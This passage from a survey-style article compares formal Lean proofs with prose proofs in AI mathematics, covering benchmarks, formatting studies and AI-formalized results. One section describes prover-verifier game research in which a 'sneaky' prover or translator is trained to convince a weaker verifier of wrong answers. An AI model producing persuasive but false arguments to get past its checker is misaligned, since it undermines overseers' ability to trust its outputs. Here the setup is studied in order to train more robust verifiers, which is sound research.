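The best models proved all 100 theorems in Lean, so no prose method could solve more of them. On these problems, the models show no capability tax in the number solved, though formal proofs may still take more tokens and money. This result doesn't extend to all of mathematics, because Ravi and colleagues chose problems that Lean users could both state and prove with Mathlib as it stood. That leaves out the fields where missing definitions would make the tax largest.

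Specialized systems are harder to compare with these models because they work under different rules. AlephProver and Harmonic's Aristotle can submit separate lemmas, while the general models must fit everything into a single proof. Aristotle, which scored 86 percent, also searched the web on 60 of the problems. AlephProver first scored 99 percent with a limit of $75 per problem. Its developer, Logical Intelligence, then asked for a $500 limit, and the system solved the one remaining problem for $113. AlephProver cost an average of $9.35 per problem, compared with 56 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

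PutnamBench, which has grown from 640 to 672 competition problems, shows how much a system built around a model can add:

| Date | Entry | Problems solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods tested | 1 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 1,024 attempts per problem | 47 |
| September 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, correcting its own proofs | 86 |
| September 2025 | HILBERT, a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 462 |
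| December 2025 | General coding agents, best set-up | 213 |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 |

The September 2025 figures come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* (2025). HILBERT pairs a general model with a specialized prover, and its score depended heavily on the general model. With the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, HILBERT solved only 88 problems. The result for coding agents comes from G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*. Its set-ups solved 220 problems between them, only seven more than the best one solved alone.

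Aleph, which Vals AI lists as AlephProver, reached its perfect score through a very large search. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the budget started at $100 per problem and rose to $300 and then $1,000 for those still unsolved, with a further $500 for the last few. The system called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on the most demanding one. The average cost was about $74, including failed attempts, and the highest was $1,469. Aleph also found 28 problems whose formal statements didn't match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections. The score shows that all these problems can be formally proved with current tools, but not that a model could write the proofs cheaply or in one attempt.

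Formal proofs can also take longer to produce. According to Axiom (2026), only eight of AxiomProver's 12 Lean proofs for the 2025 Putnam competition were ready within the exam period. A count of problems solved would not show that the other four were late.

### The Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems that write proofs in prose each scored 35 out of 42. The competition's coordinators graded and certified Google DeepMind's result using the same criteria as for students. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reported that OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organizers could not confirm how much computing power the systems had used or whether people had helped them.

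Those scores belonged to systems the public could not yet use. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored below 40 percent. In Lean, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems, the same number as the two prose systems. So the best formal and informal systems already performed about equally well on this contest in 2025, while FATE found gaps of up to 71 points. FATE tested publicly available models without tools, on more abstract mathematics.

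Comparing Lean results also takes some care. All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO asked contestants to determine something, so someone had to decide how to state each answer formally. Myers (2025) published a Lean version of the problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and argued that developers who reported Lean results without using an agreed common version deserved criticism for avoiding comparison. Myers exempted systems that read and answer in prose and use Lean only internally.

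In July 2026, several AI systems scored the maximum of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 students. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, did so in prose with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). RedNote said this was the first perfect score by a language model under the competition's official judging process, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to answer by a deadline, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026).

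Other perfect scores came from private tests. The software company Cline gave the problems to several models and had the answers graded blind. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 42, Claude Fable 5's was 41 and Kimi K3's was 35. A single run may score lower, and Cline's graders may have been stricter or more lenient than the official ones.

AxiomProver also scored 42 in July 2026, with proofs in Lean. A Lean proof doesn't need a jury to check its reasoning, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the problems. The best systems can now get full marks on the Olympiad in either prose or Lean, whereas in 2024 AlphaProof needed people to translate the problems and still fell short of gold. But the Olympiad can't measure any gap between the two approaches when both score 42, since one could solve much harder problems than the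 other, or need a hundredth of the computing power, without scoring higher.

Measuring the gap now requires harder problems. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects theorems that can be stated with about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. Its organizers prefer problems with a published prose solution, and they hoped that most of the collection would be out of reach of publicly available models at launch. AxiomProver now leads with 264 problems solved. Most of the problems already have prose solutions, so those still unsolved in Lean measure the difficulty of formalization more directly than any contest with new problems.

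## Experiments on separating the answer from its checkable form

A system that already has a prose solution can certify it by translating it into Lean, without having to reason in Lean. This suggests a third view, besides expecting a tax or a boost, that most of the loss comes from making a model solve a problem and format the solution at the same time. Solving first and translating afterwards should then remove most of the loss.

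In an invented example, a model solves 80 percent of problems in free prose but only 50 percent when it has to reason in the checkable format. If it can translate 90 percent of its correct prose solutions into that format, solving first gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent, and the tax falls from 30 points to 8. If it can translate only half of them, solving first gives 40 percent, which is worse than using the format from the start. The case for solving first therefore requires that formatting interferes with reasoning and that translation usually works. The best controlled experiments on interference come from outside proof assistants.

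### What a request for JSON costs

JSON is a data format that puts labelled fields inside braces so that software can find each item. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats like JSON. The tests used only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, to isolate the effect of the structure.

*The Format Tax* tests ten models on a writing task and three reasoning tasks (competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles). The researchers compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They requested each format and sometimes also enforced it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format's rules. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the reasoning tasks, in percentage points.

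| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
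| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models, which have open weights, all lost accuracy. Three of the four closed models did slightly better when asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano's large loss under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. In XML, it often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem.

For the open models, most of the harm came from asking for the format, not from enforcing it. Significant effects appeared in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of them were already present without enforcement. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6.

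The models seem to have shortened their reasoning. About 71 percent of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

This suggests letting the model finish its reasoning before it sees the format. In the two-pass version, the model answered freely and a second call rewrote the answer in the required format. Accuracy was on average 6.8 points higher than with a single pass, improving significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and falling significantly in only 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, but significantly lowered it in 11 combinations.

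Some of the two-pass gain must have a source other than recovered reasoning. On the science questions, four of the six open models scored 4 to 8 points higher after the second pass than in free form. Reformatting alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the second pass must have corrected some answers or made them easier for the scoring program to find.

Five models also lost between 5 and 16 points of judged writing quality when they had to write in LaTeX, and the loss remained when the researchers stripped out the markup before judging. A second pass reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points.

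### The effect of enforcement

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the harm comes from. On grade-school word problems, the effect of asking three open models for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

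Token limits can distort such comparisons, as happened in Verma's first run. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2 percent in free form, on problems where it normally scores about 92 percent, because its thinking mode was on and its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning, and the format's rules allow the correct answer Y. At each token t, constrained decoding removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If Z_t is the share of probability that was on permitted tokens, then

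P(Y with enforcement) = P(Y without enforcement) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z_t is greater than 1, so enforcement cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. For example, if the model would give the correct answer 60 percent of the time but puts 10 percent of its probability on a malformed opening token, enforcement raises the 60 percent to 0.60/0.90, or about 67 percent.

The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't contradict Verma's result. Verma switched thinking off for the final comparison, so any reasoning the models did also had to fit the grammar. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a rule imposed during the reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it blocks.

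Their experiments also favour reasoning before formatting. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, with the format enforced, five of six Qwen models did better when they reasoned freely and left the JSON until afterwards than when they reasoned inside it. The smallest model's score rose from 45.4 to 68.9 percent. However, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did the formatting in the second step, so the smaller models had some help. In a version without that help, one model reasons freely and then switches to JSON for the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens, so translating an answer into a simple format can require very little extra output.

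### Models with little capacity to spare

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in *The Format Tax*, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON lowered the model's accuracy on hard competition mathematics from 88.7 to 52.5 percent. Fan's JSON format was much more demanding, with 1,774 characters of instructions that required the known values, the approach, and a solution with a check of each step. On easy school problems, even this format changed each of the four models' scores by at most 4 points.

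Fan argues that a format lowers a model's accuracy when the problem leaves it little spare capacity. On the hard problems, requiring JSON lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 89.3 to 88.7 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3 to 34.3 percent. Haiku lost 36 points with JSON. When Fan asked it for the same information in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7 percent, so about 8 of those points came from the detailed instructions and 28 from JSON.

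Haiku's score fell mostly because its answers were too long for the token limit. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 percent of its JSON answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score up to 84.0 percent. The loss still counts as a capability tax, because the format used tokens that the model needed for reasoning, but more computation can remove most of it. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and scored only 36 percent with the larger one.

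Haiku's score also fell as the JSON format got heavier, from 90.3 percent with a light format that had a single field for reasoning to 86.0 percent with a medium one and 55.3 percent with the heavy one. The difference in format weight probably explains much of the disagreement with *The Format Tax*, which used light formats. GPT-4o dropped to 17 percent when the format had room only for the answer, because it skipped the reasoning.

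Asking the model, in a single prompt, to think freely and then rewrite its solution in JSON recovered about 80 percent of the loss for Haiku and 87 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME. It scored 96.2 percent in free form and 91.0 percent in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.092). With extended thinking, the JSON score rose to 94.7 percent. So a strong model may still lose a little accuracy when it answers in JSON on problems near its limit, but the evidence is weak.

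The evidence that Sonnet is immune also has a weakness. When Fan later repeated the test with the heavy format, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. If so, a change that users can't see can create a capability tax of about 30 points.

### How far JSON is from Lean

These experiments support the first half of the solve-then-translate view, that formatting can interfere with reasoning and that separating the two recovers most of the loss. If more demanding formats interfere more, Lean should interfere even more when a model reasons directly in it, but none of these studies tested a format nearly as demanding.

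These experiments provide much weaker evidence that translation usually works. To put a finished answer into JSON, a model only has to copy it into the right field. Translating a proof into Lean takes far more skill, and on the FATE benchmark DeepSeek-R1 failed at it even when it had already found a correct proof in prose.

The formats also differ in what they guarantee. Valid JSON can contain a wrong answer, so *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to formats whose rules encode correctness, as Lean's do. Verma tested the effect of enforcing JSON on function calls, in which a model writes a structured request to another program. Without enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid JSON every time and about 55 percent of their calls were correct, and enforcing the format changed neither figure.

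This difference partly favours Lean, because a failed Lean translation produces an error and the system can try again with the same prose proof. A JSON translation that changes the answer may go unnoticed.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

Prover-verifier games come closer to formal proof because they train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used these games on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, plays two roles, and in both it earns a reward for convincing a small model, the verifier. The helpful prover must do this with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover with wrong ones.

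The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains against it in both roles, and the sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training. A trick that works in one round should stop working in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler errors. Ideally, the game produces two properties:

- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
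- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

Unlike a kernel, which is sound by design apart from bugs, the small verifier has to learn soundness from examples and never fully achieves it. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

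Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people would also find the solutions easier to check, giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Solutions from the helpful prover stayed as easy to judge as the original model's.

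This clarity lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax, extending the earlier idea of an alignment tax. They suspected that their experiment overstated the tax, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn the first model's reasoning into a readable proof.

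### Training only the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated finding the answer from putting it in a checkable form. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, to get as many right answers as possible, and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model to rewrite the solver's solutions as either a "faithful" or a "sneaky" translator. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's final answer. When acting as the sneaky translator, the model was given the true answer and had to argue for a wrong one. A smaller verifier, based on Qwen2-1.5B, learned to tell which final answers were right.

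To calculate the reward, Kim and Lee compare four translations of the same solution. Let v′ be the verifier's score for one of them, adjusted so that the four scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The faithful translator's reward R is then:

- R = −2 if the translation changes the solver's answer, or if v′ is 0 or less;
- R = v′ if it keeps the answer, v′ is positive and the answer is right;
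- R = −v′ if it keeps the answer, v′ is positive and the answer is wrong.

A convincing translation with v′ = 1.5 therefore scores 1.5 if the answer is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. The translator never gains by changing the answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem again.

The penalty for persuasive errors is weaker than it looks because v′ can't exceed about 1.7 with four translations. Even the most convincing case for a wrong answer therefore scores better than a below-average translation, which gets −2. The verifier, which trains on wrong answers from both translators, has to provide most of the protection against these errors. Kim and Lee prove that if the game reaches its ideal equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

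On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right by itself and 56.9 percent right with the translator, which kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, in which one model both solves and explains, got 22.3 percent right. They note that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap.

The accuracy result is partly expected, because the reward requires the translator to copy the solver's answer. It is harder to show that the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. One sample solution is discouraging. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then states the correct answer, 168, without showing the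 addition that would justify it. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126.

### Right answers without a sound argument

The training labels create a related problem. They depend only on the final answer, so if the solver guesses correctly, the translator earns a reward for a convincing argument even when the argument is unsound. A Lean kernel would reject that argument, so a correct answer without a sound argument should fail unless the translator can find its own proof, which is solving rather than translating.

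Whether this counts as a loss depends on the measure. Let p be the share of problems with a right answer, s the share of those answers with a sound argument, and t the share of sound arguments that the system can translate. The system certifies pst of the problems, and the drop in the number of right answers is

p − pst = p(1 − s) + ps(1 − t).

The term p(1 − s) covers right answers without a sound argument, and ps(1 − t) covers sound arguments that the system fails to translate. In the example at the start, every right answer had a sound argument. Suppose instead that only three-quarters did, with p = 0.80 and t = 0.90 as before. The system then answers 80 percent of the problems correctly but certifies only 54 percent. Of the 26 percentage points lost, 20 come from unsupported answers and 6 from failed translations.

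On a contest such as the AIME, which grades only final answers, the tax is 26 points. On the International Mathematical Olympiad, which grades proofs, the unsupported answers would have earned few points anyway, so the tax is closer to 6. A mathematician looking for conjectures might still want all 80 answers, because a correct guess can be worth proving. In practice, the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, as with the incomplete Lean proofs on MA-ProofBench.

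## Formalizing research proofs after they are found

Research mathematicians usually find a proof first and formalize it afterwards, if at all. AI systems began the same way, by formalizing famous proofs that experts had long accepted. By autumn 2026, they were also formalizing their own new results. This is a harder test, because a new proof may be wrong and no textbook has explained it yet.

### From the prime number theorem to Fermat

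In September 2025, the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. Hales calls this only a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. It needed only limited human guidance, as Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). Hales lists several projects in between:

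| Date | What existed in prose | What the AI system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Proofs of the prime number theorem, the first from 1896 | A formal proof, with human help |
| January 2026 | Munkres's topology textbook | Large parts of the book, in 130,000 lines |
| March 2026 | Viazovska and collaborators' proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines, which pruning later cut to 200,000 |
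| May 2026 | 26 mathematics textbooks | A large part of their contents |
| September 2026 | The 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines in 11 days |

In every case, people had already written the mathematics in prose. The AI systems supplied the steps that the prose left out and the background that the formal libraries lacked.

AI systems formalized proofs far faster than people had. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took people 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines, or 25,000 per work-year. Claude wrote about 1.2 million lines a day for Fermat's Last Theorem. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, since machine-written code can be very repetitive.

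At 40 lines to a page, 13 million lines for 129 pages gives a de Bruijn factor of about 2,500, compared with the usual 5 to 10. The factor is high partly because of the repetition and partly because the prose proof relies on decades of earlier number theory, and Claude had to formalize whatever Mathlib lacked.

Length alone no longer prevents an accepted proof from being formalized in Lean. Xena describes a formal proof by Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose prose proof fills thousands of journal pages. But companies announce their successes and rarely their failures, so we can't use these examples to estimate what share of sound proofs an AI system can translate.

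Anthropic also followed this order with a new result. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but found a smaller result and offered to write it up as a paper. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then studied the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. Both checks could happen at the same time because neither depended on the other.

### OpenAI's October papers

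OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, is the largest sample of new AI mathematics. An internal model produced the results, using on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI published Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them.

Published counts of the release differ. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) and Xena both give 722 papers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706 significant results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. A few papers may share a result, which would explain the gap between 722 and 706. The figure of 377 probably reflects a narrower definition of a result. The safest total is 722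 because it counts papers in a public repository.

The counts of Lean-checked work also need care. Around 45 percent of the 722 papers is 325, but Xena also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. The smaller number may count theorems instead of papers, or come from a different date. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly 252.

If OpenAI had published only papers whose main theorem came with Lean code, it would have held back about 470 of the 722, or 65 percent. That figure overstates the long-term loss. Kevin Buzzard, who writes Xena, has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalizations were finished, so many of those papers might have met the requirement after a delay of weeks or months.

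### What three retractions can show

By November 12, three papers in OpenAI's release had been retracted, all without Lean code. The retractions are very weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, though they may well be.

About 397 papers had no Lean code. If Lean code made no difference, and three faulty papers fell at random among the 722, the chance that all three would be in that group is

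(397/722) × (396/721) × (395/720) ≈ 0.17.

By chance, all three retractions would fall outside the Lean group about one time in six. Xena attributes the retractions to "a sign error", so the papers may have shared a single mistake. If they did, the retractions count as one event, which had a 55 percent chance of falling outside the Lean group.

The error rates are also too low to compare. Three of 397 papers were retracted, or 0.8 percent. None of the 325 papers in the Lean group were retracted, but the true rate for that group could still be as high as 0.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

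The main problem, which more retractions wouldn't fix, is that OpenAI didn't choose at random which papers to formalize. Short arguments in fields that Mathlib covers well are easier to formalize in Lean and may also be less likely to contain mistakes. Some papers may lack Lean code because an error stopped the formalization. In other cases, an attempt to formalize may have exposed an error that OpenAI corrected before publication, and a count of retractions wouldn't include that benefit of using Lean.

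Readers may also look harder for mistakes in papers without a certificate, and so find more. Five weeks is a short time to find errors in 722 research papers.

A better test would be to pick 100 papers at random from those without Lean code, try to formalize them all, and count the errors found. This would also show how many sound papers the system couldn't translate, which matters just as much for estimating the capability tax.

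The kernel's check is a much better reason than the three retractions to expect fewer errors in the Lean group, but it covers only the roughly 252 papers whose code addresses the main theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at a known set of "trivial" points and at points with real part 1/2. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x.

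Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. The proof descends from a method that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, in which curves over finite fields take the place of the whole numbers. The basic trick is to build a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point one wants to count. If the polynomial has degree D and vanishes m times at each of N points, then

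mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A large m therefore puts a tight limit on N. But multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and Alpöge compares it to differentiating them. He guided the work to a setting where two ideas from a toy problem might combine. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity there with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have length √X.

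These ideas are expressed in ordinary mathematical language and do not require Lean. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments without assumptions". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, to November 16, when he and Claude reached the generalized hypothesis, which covers Dirichlet L-functions. These functions govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

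Alpöge published only the Lean code and a four-page note. In the note he said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and called it "obviously inappropriate" to post something so unreadable. Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's explanation that he couldn't produce anything readable and so "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". This suggests that he generated the long text from the Lean code, so the text is poor evidence that a complete prose proof came first.

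### Certified in a day

The maintainers of Lean and its library checked the proof overnight by working through four questions that Buzzard had posted on Xena eight days before the announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated November 21, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

The first was whether the formal statement was right. This could have taken weeks, but Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It is short enough to read here:

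```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) or s is 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Number theorists had vetted the definition before anyone had a proof to defend.

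The second question was whether the code compiled, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third was whether the code proved the intended theorem. To check this, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The last question was whether the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound.

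Mathematicians elsewhere repeated the checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files. An independent kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the final theorems depend and found no errors. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), some of the slowest runs were still going on November 22, but no check had rejected the proof.

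Alessandro Masullo's 940-page prose proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, came out on the same day. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers using AI models had reported problems. A draft that readers find gaps in may still be repairable, and nobody could confirm or rule out a 940-page proof in a day. The Lean proof was far longer, but its correctness was settled first.

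Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable version has 300,000 lines. The theorem statements stayed the same, so the checking programs could simply run again, whereas referees would have to start over on a prose proof cut this drastically. Rubinstein's run on the short version took five hours, and all six kernels accepted it.

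The formal proof was also ready for use in other results. Robin's inequality limits σ(n), the sum of the divisors of a whole number n. For every n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Mathematicians knew that this was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and someone had already formalized the connection. Volunteers joined it to the new proof, and Maier reports that the combined result passed a full check.

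An explanation for human readers has taken longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory, which grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. The guide still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove, and it relies partly on the Lean code. Here mathematicians are translating a certified formal proof into prose, rather than prose into a formal proof.

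### Did Lean help find the proof?

Lean made the proof believable. Maier points out that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. Without a formal proof, he would have been asking other number theorists to spend years on a text he couldn't fully explain.

The evidence that Lean helped with the discovery is weaker and mostly indirect. The breakthroughs Alpöge describes are analogies and guesses about which tools to combine, and a kernel can't generate those. But Lean may have helped a great deal with developing those ideas into a proof.

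The timing is one reason to think so. At the speed of the Fermat project, 17 million lines would take about 14 days to write, but the release came only four days after the end of Alpöge's timeline. Unless Claude had become several times faster, it must have been writing Lean while the search was still under way. It could then have used Lean to check which lemmas were safe to build on.

The size of the proof points the same way. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the original code. Suppose that each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error somewhere would be

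1 − (1 − 0.000001)^819,000 ≈ 56 percent.

Prose lemmas fail far more often than that. Most of the 819,000 turned out to be unnecessary, so an error in one might have done no harm. But Claude and Alpöge couldn't know in advance which ones mattered, and an exact checker let them continue without tidying up first.

Most likely, the main ideas came from informal reasoning, Lean helped Claude turn them into a complete proof, and the Lean verification then convinced everyone else. This mostly fits solve then translate, though the two stages probably overlapped. Without a prose-only attempt by the same model for comparison, nobody can say whether Lean sped up the work or slowed it down.

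### Proofs that people could check for themselves

Mathematicians accepted two other famous AI results of 2026 without using a proof assistant. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane could grow only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

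The other result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, needed even less checking. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers to another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has the inverse (u, v) → (u − v², v), which is also polynomial. To test a map, one writes its partial derivatives in a square table, called the Jacobian matrix, and computes the determinant. In this example,

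det [1, 2y; 0, 1] = 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1.

The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, one computes the determinant and confirms that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick, though a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

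A Lean proof would have added little confidence to the Jacobian result, since any computer algebra program can do the calculation. For the unit distance result, it would have saved experts some time. But mathematicians can find nine readers for a proof only when the problem is famous. Having nine people read each of OpenAI's 722 October papers would take about 6,500 readings.

Prose proofs also have to be readable before experts can check them. Quanta Magazine describes another proof by Alpöge and Claude, which he released as a paper of nearly 100 pages. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. Early signs suggested the proof was right, but experts were still working towards a consensus, helped by a clearer account by Phillip Engel. Lean would have accepted an equally clumsy formal proof at once, provided every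 step was valid.

Checking a proof themselves gives mathematicians an understanding of it that they lacked at first with the Riemann proof. On the day of its release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could confirm the proof with full certainty, understand it or take responsibility for it. The certification resolved the first objection within a day, but not the other two. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority", because the reader hasn't followed the argument. The nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance result had followed its argument and could explain it to others.

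## What a passed check does and does not establish

Anyone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted its proof needs to know what that check covers. On Xena in November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
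4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

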